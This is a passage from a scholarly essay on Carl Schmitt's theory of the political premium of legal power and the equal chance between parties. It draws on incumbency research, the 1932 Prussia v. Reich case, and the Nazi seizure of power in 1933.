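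Kirchheimer had noticed how uneven the answers were. Adair–Toteff describes how Kirchheimer's 1930 essay on the Weimar constitution compared two states that defied the national government in 1923. In Thuringia, which leaned towards socialism, troops marched in, the state's leaders lost their posts and new elections followed. Conservative Bavaria got a gentlemen's agreement. Kirchheimer attributed the difference to politics and economic interest. But President Friedrich Ebert was himself a Social Democrat, so this was hardly a case of a party favouring its own side. The government also had reason to doubt that the army would move against Bavaria. Discretion under an open-ended term often benefits the strong, even if they are not the government's allies.

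Fame is also distinct from the political premium. A prime minister gains votes from being on television every night, but a film star who runs for office has the same advantage without ever having held office. A prime minister who retires also keeps the fame, while the power to decide what counts as a danger passes to the successor on the same day.

The premium covers acts that are lawful, or that people could reasonably think lawful at the time. Some abuses of office are easy to distinguish from it because they break a clear rule, as when a minister has ballots burned, or pays for party posters out of the ministry's budget where the law forbids it. Near the border the two look alike. If the police chief in the rally example knew that there was no danger, the ban was an abuse, but the organisers, the bus company and at first the court would have seen the same order and the same stated reason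 as in a lawful ban. The premium can therefore hide abuse until someone has examined the facts.

Control over election dates and electoral law also helps incumbents. A British prime minister can ask for an election when the polls look good, and a parliamentary majority can redraw districts or raise the share of votes a party needs to win seats. The law expressly grants these powers too. Someone who objects to them can ask for a fixed election date or an independent boundary commission, but neither would help the organisers of the banned rally.

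Schmitt himself did not keep to this boundary. As Huhnholz points out in Voigt, he added near the end of the chapter that lawful possession of power brings control of the spoils of office and, through taxes and levies, of the whole national income. He was thinking of what he called a quantitatively total state, one that has spread into every area of social life. The power to tax is express, so on a strict definition it falls outside the premium. Yet a government that decides which towns get a railway station or which firms get a loan has a great deal of discretion over money, and the people who depend on it know this. It seems fair to count that discretion as part of the premium, but not the tax itself, since the premium would then mean no more than governing.

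### What studies of incumbency measure

Political scientists have measured something that sounds similar, the incumbency advantage, which is the extra votes a candidate or party gets from already holding a seat. It is hard to isolate because people who hold seats tend to be popular anyway. The economist David Lee therefore studied elections to the US House of Representatives between 1946 and 1998 that were almost ties. A party that barely wins a district is on average much like one that barely loses, so if the winners do better next time, holding the seat is probably the reason. Lee found that narrow winners got about eight percentage points more of the vote in the next election than narrow losers and were 40 to 45 percentage points more likely to win it.

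The effect varies between countries. Jens Hainmueller and Holger Kern applied the same method to German constituencies and found that holding a constituency raised the party's list vote by about 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Leigh Linden found that in India after 1991, sitting members of parliament were about 14 percentage points less likely to win than comparable challengers.

These studies of the incumbency advantage compare people who hold seats with people who do not, so they count opposition members of Congress as incumbents. Such members have a staff, an office and a familiar name, but they do not have government powers such as banning a rally. The incumbency advantage also seems to be largely personal. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall used term limits in American state legislatures to separate the member's personal advantage from the party's, and found that the party's was close to zero.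 Schmitt's premium, by contrast, comes with the office, whoever holds it.

Research on whole governments comes closer to Schmitt's subject, and its results raise a difficulty for his argument. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam found that the average government in an established democracy loses about two and a quarter per cent of the vote after a normal period in office. Governments make opponents and disappoint some of their supporters. If the premium helps governments in ordinary times, it does not help enough to offset this loss.

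A defender of Schmitt could answer that he called the premium relatively calculable in normal times and was worried about abnormal ones. The figures cannot settle this, because they come from elections that took place, among parties that were allowed to run. A party that the government has dissolved has no vote share to record. If a government shuts out its rivals for good, its country no longer counts as an established democracy, so the sample excludes the most successful uses of the premium. Most studies would also miss an effect as small as the one in the rally example, where the 250 voters who changed the result were a quarter of one per cent of the electorate.

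So the statistics give a rough upper limit on how much the premium helps governments that go on to face fair elections, but no estimate of how much it could help a government determined to avoid them.

### Technical progress as a premium

Schmitt returned to the premium in "The Legal World Revolution" (1978), the last work he published. He was responding to a book by Santiago Carrillo, the leader of the Spanish communists, who wanted to reach socialism peacefully and through the existing state. Schmitt took the book as proof that revolutionaries had learned from Hitler's lawful rise, while lawyers had not. According to Jokubaitis's *The Permanent Legal World Revolution*, Schmitt wrote that any party, whatever its aims, could now obtain "the unavoidable political premiums of the legal holding of state power" and use them to remake the state.

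The essay also adds a source of premium that lies outside the law. For centuries, in Schmitt's account, legitimacy had meant continuity, so a king ruled rightfully because his family had ruled before him. In the twentieth century people came to look for legitimacy in the future, and a government could claim to be rightful because it was bringing about what was coming anyway. Schmitt used "progress" to mean accelerating scientific, technical and industrial development. Left and right could both appeal to it, because it was compatible with almost any programme. But only the party in office could turn its version of progress into law and compel people to obey, an advantage Schmitt called the "most incalculable of all premiums".

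This premium seems to connect to the three parts Schmitt described in 1932 mainly through the presumption of legality. If people already believe that development is good and unstoppable, they are readier to accept a doubtful order that a minister describes as necessary for it. Opponents then look like enemies of progress instead of members of another party. Such a premium would also be hard to calculate, because people know from experience roughly what a threat to public order looks like, but nobody knows what technology will require in twenty years.

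A West German dispute of those years shows the appeal and the limits of the argument. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in the south-west. Hans Filbinger, the head of the state government, warned that without the plant the lights would start to go out by the end of the decade. He had the licence, the police and a forecast that few people could check. The protesters held on, and an administrative court stopped the project in 1977. Nobody ever built the plant, and the blackouts Filbinger had predicted did not happen.

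So the appeal to progress can fail, and others can make it too. An opposition can promise faster growth or better hospitals, and when growth stops, opponents will turn the argument against the government in office. Schmitt noticed a narrower advantage than his language suggests. A government can act on its forecast before anyone can test it. This closely resembles immediate enforceability, except that the government is acting on a prediction rather than a legal claim.

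The essay repeats a theme from Schmitt's post-war writings, that legality itself was a product of the technical age. Günther objects that this picture of an overpowering technical world conveniently left nobody responsible. The objection also has force against the grander passages of 1978, because ministers choose which technologies to promote and which objections to ignore, and they remain answerable for those choices even when they say that progress left them no alternative.

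Jokubaitis, who is sympathetic to Schmitt, applies the idea to the European Union. In his view, the EU's supporters use its institutions to teach the nations "European patriotism" in the name of progress. This stretches the concept a long way, because people who believe in a cause and hold office usually use the office to promote it. To show a premium, one would have to point to particular doubtful decisions that took effect because of who made them.

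### Whether a government could do without the premium

All three powers seem indispensable. Legislators cannot foresee every epidemic, flood or crowd, so they have to use words like "danger" in statutes and let someone apply them. If official orders were not treated as valid until a court confirmed them, a driver could ignore a traffic policeman and a restaurant could ignore a health inspector. If every lawsuit suspended an order, the owner of a collapsing building could keep tenants in it for years by appealing. A natural objection is that Schmitt only described how any government works and did not show a defect in parliamentary rule.

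Schmitt conceded much of this, writing that no state can manage without such open-ended terms. The equal chance depends on the powers these terms grant, because a party whose meetings the SA breaks up every week needs police who can act the same evening on a judgement of danger.

Schmitt claimed that only the equal chance gives the losers a reason to obey, and that the winners cease to be on equal terms with everyone else simply by taking office. He did not argue that a better parliament would abolish the premium. If the premium is unavoidable, so is the inequality, and the objection confirms his premise. Lipphardt (1975), in *Die Gleichheit der politischen Parteien vor der öffentlichen Gewalt*, argued for strictly equal treatment of parties but still listed the premium among the tendencies that dissolve the equal chance.

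Yet a government can hold the premium for years without violating the equal chance, which requires a legally open way to a majority, not equal odds. The organisers of the banned rally belonged to a lawful party with candidates on the ballot, and they could try again. The premium made it harder for them to win power, but they could still do so legally. Schmitt must also show that a government will use the premium to close the legal way to a majority, and the existence of the three powers does not establish that.

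The premium also varies in size, which Schmitt hardly considered. Legislators can reduce it by replacing "danger to public order" with a narrower phrase or requiring the police to give evidence for a ban. They can also let a lawsuit suspend the ban, as German law now does for many administrative orders, with exceptions for urgent police measures. If a court had ruled within two days, the premium would still have existed in principle, but the rally could have gone ahead. In a federal state, rival parties can hold office at different levels at once, so each has its own premium.

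Above all, the premium changes hands when two parties alternate in office. Each suffers from it for some years and benefits from it for others, so a party that expects to lose one day has a reason to use it with restraint. This gives the losers roughly what Schmitt said they needed, a rule that the other side will also have to live under when it loses office. It works only as long as alternation is a real prospect.

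Schmitt wrote his letter of 1968 under West Germany's grand coalition, in which the two largest parties governed together with about nine tenths of the seats in parliament. He thought that in such a period the premium would automatically become a standing practice that rewarded the parties already sharing power. His worry was reasonable, since no sizable opposition was left to take over. The following year, the Social Democrats formed a government with the small Free Democratic Party, and the Christian Democrats went into opposition for the first time since the founding of the state.

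## Why Schmitt held that the principle defeats itself

Each party can rely on the equal chance only as long as the others keep to it. Schmitt asked what happens when one party means to win power lawfully and then end its rivals' lawful chance of winning it. The others can let this disloyal party compete like any other, or they can reserve the equal chance for parties that would grant it in return. Schmitt argued that the equal chance is lost either way.

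### Letting every party compete

Suppose a party among the 100 citizens openly promises to abolish elections. Nobody bans it, and it wins 51 votes. It is now the lawful government, and its law against all other parties is as valid as any tax law. In Schmitt's image, the majority shuts the door of legality behind it and treats the people hammering on the other side as common criminals.

The damage is so great because it is permanent. A loyal party's victory lasts until the next election, but a disloyal party can end the series of elections by winning once. Even a 5 percent chance at each election gives it about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of winning at least once in ten elections, or forty years of four-year terms.

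A disloyal party may not need 51 votes. The Nazis won 37 percent of the vote in July 1932, and a party of that size can enter government if others invite it. Once there, it holds the political premium like any other incumbent.

### Reserving the equal chance for loyal parties

Schmitt wrote that one can keep the equal chance open only to those who would certainly do the same in return. Anything else, he argued, would be suicide in practice and would also violate the principle. The outvoted 49 percent had a reason to obey because the other side would have to follow the same rule when it lost. A party that will not follow the rule cannot offer this reason, so excluding it seems to apply the principle of equal chance rather than make an exception to it.

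But somebody has to decide which parties are disloyal, and the evidence concerns what they would do in future. In September 1930 Hitler swore before Germany's highest court that his party would come to power only by legal means. He added that it would then give the state the form it thought right. The following year, as Adair–Toteff recounts, Chancellor Brüning replied that a party is not practising legality if it declares that it will break the legal barriers once it has legally come to power.

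Brüning was right about Hitler, but he was also the head of the government, and Hitler was its most dangerous rival. Schmitt's argument depends on both facts. "Disloyal" and "hostile to the state" are open-ended legal terms, and the incumbent applies them, gets the benefit of the doubt and can enforce the result at once. A government that may exclude disloyal parties can therefore judge any party that threatens to beat it disloyal.

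Kirchheimer had described something like this in his 1932 essay. In Adair-Toteff's summary, officials stopped Communists from assembling and took down their placards because of the party's suspected goals, not because anyone had broken a specific police order. Officials tolerated more from the Nazis, whose goals they regarded as conservative. Kirchheimer complained that the Communists had no neutral tribunal to turn to. The government had not misjudged a loyal party, since the Communists did want to overthrow the republic, but officials held them to a stricter standard than the Nazis, who were also disloyal.

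### Legality as a weapon

Nobody asks who is loyal in quiet times, but Schmitt thought the principle of equal chance so delicate that serious doubt about any participant's loyalty makes it unworkable. The party in office will then insist on its right to judge which parties are legal, and the opposition will insist on judging for itself whether it still has a chance. Each side accuses the other of breaking the law and poses as the guardian of the constitution.

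If the rules are about to collapse, the party in office at that moment will decide what replaces them, so each side has a reason to act first. Each then uses bans, electoral rules and court orders to disable the other, although both may be acting lawfully and sincerely believe that they are only defending themselves.

So the argument assumes that the incumbent is the only available judge of loyalty, that a principle which can destroy itself in this way is no good as a principle, and that distrust leads to a race for power. All three assumptions are open to challenge.

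### Courts as judges of loyalty

A constitution could let a court decide the question of disloyal parties. Schmitt anticipated this proposal in the book and replied that an impartial third party, whether a judge or anyone else, would stand above parliament, and that this would end the parliamentary legislative state.

This is true by definition, since he had defined such a state as one in which parliament has the last word. But it proves less than he wanted, because a country that lets a court decide whether a party may run still has parties that compete and a majority that makes nearly all its laws. If the pure type cannot protect its own principle of justice, that is a good reason not to adopt that type.

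He had made a stronger case against courts in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931). As Vinx explains in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Schmitt distinguished between plain and disputed violations of the constitution. If a statute plainly contradicts the text, as a ban on every opposition party would, any ordinary court can refuse to apply it, and no special court is needed. But reasonable people disagree about most cases, as they might about whether a party that promises a "new order" means to abolish elections. A court that settles such a case makes a political decision that belongs to the people.

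Kelsen answered Schmitt's book the same year. He pointed out that parliament and the government are the bodies most likely to break the constitution, and that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. He agreed that judges make political choices when the law is unclear, but he thought that every official who applies a law does so to some degree. Vinx adds that Schmitt's objection applies equally to his own candidate, the president. If settling a disputed constitutional question amounts to making the constitution, then a president who settles one is also making the constitution.

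However, courts can be partisan too. Kirchheimer observed that German courts of the time tended to rule against Communists and in favour of Nazis. Erwin Bumke, the conservative judge who presided over the Prussian case in 1932, later sided with the Nazi regime. A government that stays in office long enough can also fill a court with its supporters.

Unlike an incumbent, though, judges do not get to govern if they exclude a party. They also cannot open a case on their own initiative, they have to hear the party they may exclude, and they normally publish their reasons. Schmitt was right that someone has to judge and that whoever does so may be biased, but it doesn't follow that the judge has to be the person who gains from the verdict.

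The harder problem is what standard the court should apply. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, raises this against Kelsen, although he shares Kelsen's hostility to Schmitt. Kelsen wanted judges to check the executive, but he also held that when the written rules do not settle a case, legal science cannot determine which of two possible decisions is correct. A judge who let a government exclude its rivals under a vague article would then be legally no worse than one who stopped it. Dyzenhaus concludes that Kelsen's theory offers no legal reason to reject what Schmitt argued in court.

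Dyzenhaus prefers the answer of Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist who also took part in the Prussian case. Heller argued that no power granted by a constitution can be unlimited, because the constitution also limits it. Where the text is unclear, judges should read it in the light of the principles that make it a democratic constitution, such as equality before the law. This gives a court much more guidance than Kelsen did, but it relies on judges who accept those principles, and Germany had too few of them in 1932.

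How much the judges' politics matter depends partly on how vague the rule is. In *The End of Law*, Scheuerman (2020) argues that the real difficulty Schmitt identified is legal indeterminacy, the problem that legal rules often fail to settle the case at hand. The traditional liberal remedy is to make laws general, clear, public, stable and applicable only to future acts. This never removes discretion entirely, but it can greatly reduce it. A rule against parties that keep a private army leaves a judge far less discretion than a rule against parties "hostile to the state". In an earlier article, *Carl Schmitt's Critique of Liberal Constitutionalism* (1996), Scheuerman objects that Schmitt caricatured liberal legal thought. The objection seems fair here, because Schmitt reasoned that since some discretion always remains, the incumbent may do as it likes.

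### Breaking a principle and refuting it

A defender of the equal chance can reply that a party that shuts its rivals out of power has violated the principle but hasn't refuted it, just as breaking a promise doesn't show that promises should not be kept. By Schmitt's own reasoning, the people shut out no longer have any reason to obey except fear. The principle therefore still bears on whether they should obey, even after they have lost their equal chance.

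This doesn't quite meet Schmitt's point. He argued that a disloyal party can break the rule, but also that the loyal parties help to destroy the equal chance by respecting it, because they let the disloyal party run and then hand over the ministries when it wins. Keeping a promise can do similar harm, as when someone returns a borrowed weapon to a friend who has become dangerous. Most people would say that the promise has an implied exception for such cases. An exception to the equal chance is more troubling because the incumbent would decide when it applies.

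Kelsen was prepared to accept the loss of democracy. In an article of April 1932, he wrote that a democracy must not try to save itself by dictatorship, and that democrats must stay true to their flag even when the ship is sinking. His position is consistent, and it shows that the principle of equal chance does not contradict itself. But that is a lot to ask of citizens, including those who would have voted to keep democracy's enemies out of power.

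A better option than either of Schmitt's two is a constitution that lets every party compete but denies every winner the power to exclude its rivals. In the example of the 100 citizens, the party that wins 51 votes may govern, tax and nationalise, but its law against other parties is void. The limit applies to loyal and disloyal parties alike, so nobody has to guess at their intentions. Kirchheimer and Leites had something similar in mind when they wanted to protect the suffrage and fixed parliamentary terms from any majority.

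Someone still has to decide whether a law crosses the limit, but this is easier than judging a party's plans, because anyone can read a statute that cancels the next election. But by the time there is a statute to annul, the disloyal party controls the police and may ignore the judges. A limit on winners will probably stop a government that still cares about acting lawfully, but it may only embarrass one that doesn't. This is the best argument for keeping some power to exclude a party before it wins, even though incumbents might abuse that power.

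Schmitt could reply that such a constitution is no longer neutral, because it places the equal chance above whatever a majority happens to want. He would be right, which suggests that his dilemma refutes the idea that a system can protect every political aim equally, including the aim of ending equal protection. Dyzenhaus sees the same difficulty in the liberalism of John Rawls, which tries to avoid resting on any one view of the good life. Dyzenhaus argues that liberals are caught between a neutrality that permits anything and one that secretly favours liberal values, and that they should argue openly that democracy is right. Democrats who do so give up neutrality but can keep the equal chance.

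### Suspicion and the race to act first

Schmitt thought that serious doubt about a rival's loyalty was enough to make the equal chance unworkable. A small calculation shows when that is true. Suppose a governing party has just lost an election and must decide whether to hand over power. Score the possible results as follows, with figures invented for the purpose:

- If the rival is loyal, the party will govern again before long. That is worth 60.
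- If the rival is disloyal, the party will never govern again. That is worth 0.
- If the party closes the door itself, it keeps office at the price of strikes, violence and a bad conscience. That is worth 40.

Let *q* be the probability that the rival is disloyal. Handing over power is then worth 60 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 40 as long as *q* is below one third. A party should still hand over power if it sees a 20 percent risk, but not if it sees a 50 percent risk. Doubt about the rival's loyalty is therefore not enough by itself to make refusing the better choice, though a lot of doubt may be.

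Institutions such as a court that officials obey or an army that refuses unlawful orders can stop a party in power from shutting out its rivals. Suppose they stop half of all attempts. The party still gets its 60 if they stop its rival, but it gets 0 if they stop its own attempt.

| Whose attempts the institutions can stop | Value of handing over | Value of closing the door | Handing over is better if *q* is |
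|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 60 × (1 − *q*) | 40 | below 1/3 |
| Half of the rival's | 60 − 30*q* | 40 | below 2/3 |
| Half of anyone's | 60 − 30*q* | 20 | anything at all |

In the last row, the incumbent does better to hand over power even to a rival that is certain to be disloyal, because handing over is then worth 30 and shutting it out only 20. The institutions do not have to work every time, but they must bind whoever is in office.

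The first row also shows how Schmitt's race starts. Suppose both parties are loyal and each sees a 30 percent risk in the other, so neither closes the door. Then a rumour raises one party's estimate to 40 percent, and closing the door now looks better to it. Its rival can work this out and has to regard the first party as dangerous, whatever its real intentions. Two loyal parties can therefore ruin the equal chance without either wanting to. In the last row, the rumour makes no difference.

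Both results have occurred. In the United States, the Federalists made it a crime in 1798 to publish malicious criticism of the government and prosecuted opposition editors. Many of them thought Thomas Jefferson a danger to the republic, and Jefferson's supporters feared that the Federalists would cling to office. After the election of 1800, the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose a president and two governors readied their militias, but the Federalists gave up power.

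In Spain, by contrast, the largest party after the 1933 election was a Catholic conservative one whose leader would not commit himself to the republic. The Socialists, who had seen what happened in Germany and Austria, threatened an uprising if that party entered the government. The party received three ministries in October 1934, and the army crushed the uprising that followed. Many conservatives took the uprising as proof that the left would never accept defeat. Civil war broke out in 1936, for this and many other reasons.

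Schmitt described a real danger, but he treated it as what normally happens to the equal chance in any crisis. His claim fits Weimar fairly well because Weimar was close to the case in the first row of the table. Few people in 1932 expected the courts or the army to stop a right-wing government from shutting out the left.

### Brecht and Schmitt in court

The dilemma came up in October 1932, within two months of the book's publication, when a constitutional court in Leipzig heard Prussia's complaint against the Reich over the removal of the Prussian government that July. Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant, opened the case for Prussia, and Schmitt was one of the Reich's counsel. Dinopoulos writes in *Legalizing Schmitt's "Legality and Legitimacy"* that Brecht began his argument by quoting page 37 of the German edition, the passage about keeping the chance open only for those who would do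 the same.

It suited Prussia well. Brecht contended that the Nazis intended to keep power for good once they had it, so the Prussian government had to use every lawful step to keep them out. He also reminded the court that in August President Hindenburg had refused to give the Nazis the whole government, saying they meant to use its power one-sidedly. If the president could judge the party this way, it was hard to see why Prussia's ministers were wrong to do the same.

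Schmitt replied that Brecht had missed the real question, which was who decides whether a party is illegal. In Dyzenhaus's account, he told the court that a party to the conflict would decide this in its own interest, so only an independent government could make the decision. He saw Prussia as a state "occupied" by one of the parties, which was claiming the right to name the enemies of the constitution.

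Dyzenhaus thinks that Brecht misread the passage. As Dyzenhaus reads it, Schmitt meant that a parliamentary democracy cannot tell its friends from its enemies and defend itself, because it pretends that politics has no enemies. Schmitt was not saying that it should defend itself. Dyzenhaus is probably right about what Schmitt intended. But the wording supports Brecht, since Schmitt had written that keeping the chance open for a disloyal party violates the principle. A reader who wants to preserve the equal chance can take this as permission to defend it, as Brecht did.

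Schmitt's reply was strong against Prussia, where the Social Democrats were competing with the Nazis for power and had an obvious interest in finding the Nazis disloyal. It was weaker in assuming that the Reich government, which he wanted to make that judgment instead, was independent. Papen's cabinet had no party majority behind it, and Heller pointed out that it had no mandate from the Reichstag either. Schmitt considered this a merit, because he thought a government with a parliamentary majority belonged to its parties. But Papen's cabinet still depended on a party outside the government, and it had lifted the ban on the SA to win Hitler's toleration.

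Schmitt indignantly rejected Prussia's comparison of the Nazis with the Communists. He explained that the Reich had changed its treatment of the Nazi movement because millions of Germans supported it. That was true, but more than five million people had voted Communist in July, and nearly eight million had voted for the Social Democrats. Nor can anyone tell from the size of a party's vote whether it would let others replace it. By the test in Schmitt's own book, a large disloyal party is more dangerous than a small one. His independent judge had used a different standard, which favoured the party whose toleration it had sought.

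Schmitt also denied that the court could make the final decision. He accepted that it was a guardian of the constitution, but only for questions suited to judges, and he considered this one political and therefore a matter for the president. He also argued that the removed ministers had no right to complain for Prussia, because the president's commissioner had already replaced them. Dyzenhaus objects that this assumes the replacement was lawful, which was the question the court was supposed to decide. Schmitt's argument takes the presumption of legality as far as it can go. An order is normally valid until a court rules otherwise, but on his argument the order itself would have removed the people who could ask for that ruling.

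The exchange does little to settle who decides. Schmitt showed that Prussia was not impartial, and Prussia's side showed the same about the Reich. This is a reason to want a judge who is neither of them, but Schmitt was asking the only such judge present, the court, to stand aside.

### A president as guardian

Schmitt's solution is a constitutional core that no majority may change and a president who protects it. In *Constitutional Theory*, he described the core as the basic choices he thought the German people had made in the revolution of 1918: democracy, a republic, a federal state, parliamentary representation and the rule of law. Parliament may amend individual articles, but it may not use the amending power to replace these choices.

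If majorities can shut their rivals out of power, it makes sense to put a core of the constitution beyond their reach. Benjamin Schupmann, one of the more sympathetic recent interpreters, takes this to be the lasting part of Schmitt's work. In his reading, Schmitt saw that under mass democracy a constitution must specify whether the will of the people has limits, and his theory of the core helps to justify such limits. One can accept this argument without sharing Schmitt's politics.

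But the core that Schmitt wanted is wider than the dilemma requires. Vinx notes that, in Schmitt's view, no amendment could lawfully turn Weimar from a liberal democracy into a socialist one. A socialist party that nationalised industry and then held an election on time would respect the equal chance, since its opponents could win and privatise industry again. Schmitt's core would still bar the party's programme, whatever its share of the vote. A core made to protect the equal chance would cover elections, parties and the freedom to campaign, and leave economic policy to the voters.

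The dilemma shows that someone has to judge and that the parties in parliament are badly placed to do it, but not that the judge should be the president. Schmitt chose the president on the grounds that the whole people elected him and that he stood above the parties. He borrowed the idea of a neutral power from Benjamin Constant, a French liberal of the early nineteenth century, who thought a king could play that role between parliament and ministers. Kelsen replied that Constant's king was neutral because he left governing to others, whereas Germany's president was governing by decree.

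The whole people did not elect Hindenburg either. He won the second round in April 1932 with 53 percent of the vote, against 37 percent for Hitler and 10 percent for Ernst Thälmann, the Communist leader. By Schmitt's own argument about the 51 and 49 percent, the remaining 47 percent had no reason to accept this result unless they could reverse it later or wanted the same things as the majority. They plainly did not want the same things. A presidential election is therefore another vote among a divided people, and its winner is another incumbent.

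This incumbent would hold a larger political premium than any parliamentary majority. His term was seven years, against four for the Reichstag, and he could dissolve the Reichstag if it annulled his decrees. Article 48 also listed rights that the president could suspend. Schmitt claimed that this list limited only suspension, so the president could infringe other articles whenever an emergency required it, although most readers would take the list to mean that he had to respect the other rights. As Vinx explains, Schmitt distinguished between suspending an article, which sets it aside for every official, and infringing it in a particular case by a measure that the president orders himself. Schmitt cited a member of the constituent assembly who had said that Article 48 would even permit poison gas.

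Since Schmitt also kept the courts out of political questions, the president alone would decide what counts as an emergency, who had caused it and what to do about it. That includes deciding which parties are enemies of the constitution, and one of those parties may well be running a candidate against him. Hitler, Hindenburg's main opponent in the spring of 1932, really was disloyal, but Schmitt's theory would have given the president the same power against a loyal challenger.

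Schmitt's defenders can point out that he meant emergency powers to be temporary and to restore the existing order. Dyzenhaus answers that this limit means nothing if the executive alone decides when the emergency begins and ends. Heller judged a measure by whether it aimed at a return to normal constitutional government, which is a workable test. Ebert's decrees in the early years mostly passed it because he was trying to give parliamentary democracy time to become established, whereas Papen's cabinet treated parliamentary democracy as the emergency.

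Law need not give way in a crisis, either. Dinopoulos reports that Hans Peters, another of Prussia's advocates, quoted a later page of Schmitt's book, on the need for extraordinary action in extreme situations. Peters told the court that ordinary legal norms prove useful in exactly such situations. *Carl Schmitt's Critique of Liberal Constitutionalism* similarly argues that liberal states have developed effective rules for emergencies. For example, a constitution can require parliament to renew emergency powers every few weeks, or forbid the government to dissolve parliament while those powers last, but Weimar's did neither.

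The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who draw on Schmitt, offer a different defence. They argue that courts and legislatures always act too late to control a president in a crisis, and that public opinion provides the real check. Vinx replies that a president who needs only the majority's support is free to bully everyone else, and that people cannot take part in politics on equal terms if the executive may treat them as enemies at any time. This reply is especially strong when applied to the equal chance, because the party that needs protection has not yet won a majority, so public opinion is by definition not yet on its side.

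John McCormick called his introduction to the translation of Schmitt's book *Identifying or Exploiting the Paradoxes of Constitutional Democracy?* Schmitt's remedy suggests that he did both. He saw that a parliament without fixed commitments can vote away the equal chance, but he then proposed a ruler who could act without a vote. In an earlier book, which Twist quotes, McCormick observed that Schmitt's unconstrained decision is potentially as "substanceless" as the formalism he attacked in Kelsen. Scheuerman's overall view is that Schmitt sometimes asked insightful questions and consistently answered them in the worst possible way. Schmitt distrusted the incumbent as a judge of its rivals and then gave that role to an incumbent who had an army, so the judgement seems fair, though harsh.

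## Three cases of shutting rivals out by law: Prussia in 1932, Germany in 1933, Hungary after 2010

Schmitt's image of the closing door implies that a party in office can shut its rivals out without breaking the law. He had an example to argue about in Prussia while he was writing the book in 1932, and a much worse one followed in Germany as a whole in 1933.

### A rule change in Prussia, April 1932

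A coalition of Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre Party and left liberals had governed Prussia for most of the republic's life. It faced a state election on 24 April 1932, two weeks after the second round of the presidential election, and expected to lose its majority.

Prussia's parliament elected the head of the state government, the minister-president. Under the old rule, a candidate needed an absolute majority to win on the first ballot. If nobody got one, the two leading candidates went into a run-off, and the one with more votes won. On 12 April the outgoing parliament changed its standing orders to require an absolute majority in the later ballots too. *CHECK TO NAZI’S HOPES* (1932), a cable from Berlin printed in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News, reported that the change had averted the fear of a minority Nazi government.

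The Nazis then won 162 of the 423 seats. The German Nationalists, their likely allies, won 31, the governing parties 163 and the Communists 57.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in a run-off | More than the other candidate | 212, if everyone votes |
| A Nazi with Nationalist support | 193, enough to win unless the Communists back the coalition | 193, not enough |
| A candidate of the old coalition | 163, enough only with Communist help | 163, enough only with Communist help |
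| If nobody wins | Could hardly happen | The old cabinet stays on as caretaker |

No party or coalition assembled the 212 votes needed to elect a new minister-president. The cabinet of Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, resigned in May but stayed on as a caretaker. It kept command of the Prussian police, and with it the political premium, until Papen removed it on 20 July.

Mehring's *Die „Ehre Preußens“ in der „legalen Revolution“* describes an article in which Schmitt defended the July removal and questioned whether the caretaker cabinet was legal at all, since only the rule change had kept it in power. The objection fits Schmitt's book well, because a majority about to lose its seats had used its last days to make itself harder to replace.

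Kirchheimer and Leites's distinction between a formal and a material chance helps resolve part of this, since the Nazis' 162 seats out of 423 were not a majority. The amendment removed a way to govern without a majority. The Nazis could still find a partner, and with the Centre Party they would have had 229 seats. The two parties negotiated that summer but could not agree. Any majority in the new parliament could also have restored the old rule, since it was only a standing order.

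But in practice the new rule favored the incumbent. A challenger needed 212 votes to take office, while Braun could stay on as caretaker without any. The coalition would probably not have passed the rule if it had expected to come first in the next election, and it could have delayed the change until after that election. So Schmitt had a point about the timing and the caretaker, though the amendment still allowed a rival to win office. Lipphardt traces the present use of *Chancengleichheit*, the usual German term for equality of opportunity between parties, to a 1952 essay by Hans Schneider about this amendment.

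### Thuringia, September 2024

A dispute in the east German state of Thuringia looks similar at first. In the election of 1 September 2024, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) came first with 32 of 88 seats, or 36 percent, close to the Nazis' 38 percent in Prussia. The standing orders gave the largest party the right to propose the parliament's president. The Christian Democrats and a new left-wing party, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, wanted to let every party nominate a candidate from the first ballot.

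The oldest member willing to serve chairs a new parliament's first session, and in this case he belonged to the AfD. On 26 September he refused to put the proposed change to a vote. The Christian Democrats went to the state's constitutional court, which ruled the next day that the members could set their own rules before electing a president. On 28 September they changed the rule and elected a Christian Democrat as president with 54 votes.

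In both cases a party with a little over a third of the seats lost something that coming first would have given it, because other parties changed the rules just before the vote. But in Prussia an outgoing majority made the rule for a parliament that voters had not yet elected, while in Thuringia the newly elected members made it for themselves. The Prussian vote also decided who would govern. The Thuringian vote decided who would be the parliament's president, who has the important job of running its sittings but does not command the police. The new Prussian parliament did elect a Nazi to the equivalent post in May 1932.

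In Thuringia, the AfD member who chaired the parliament for the day used the discretion of his office. He held a very small political premium, since his reading of the rules stood only until the court overruled him about a day later. No one changed the rule that most resembles the old Prussian one. Thuringia's constitution still lets a candidate for minister-president win on a third ballot with the most votes. Amending it takes two thirds of the members, and the other parties did not have that many without the AfD.

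### Germany from January to July 1933

Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. He did not have to, because the Nazis and the Nationalists together held fewer than 250 of the 584 seats in the Reichstag. Mehring shows that Schmitt had helped to draft one of the plans to keep the Nazis out by postponing elections indefinitely, which the constitution did not allow. In January Schmitt suggested a less blatant breach of the constitution, in which the president would not recognise a vote of no confidence. Kurt von Schleicher, then chancellor, kept to the older plan, but Hindenburg feared impeachment and refused to support him.

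On the evening of 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag's chamber. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended the seven basic rights listed in that article and let the national government take over the powers of the states. Police arrested thousands of Communists. The decree's stated purpose was to ward off communist violence, but the government also used it to silence the Social Democratic press. The government made very large use of the premium when it decided that Social Democratic newspapers were part of the communist danger.

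The government left the Communist Party on the ballot for the election of 5 March, and the party won 81 of 647 seats. The Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote and 288 seats, so even after arresting opponents and closing their newspapers they needed the Nationalists' 52 seats for a majority.

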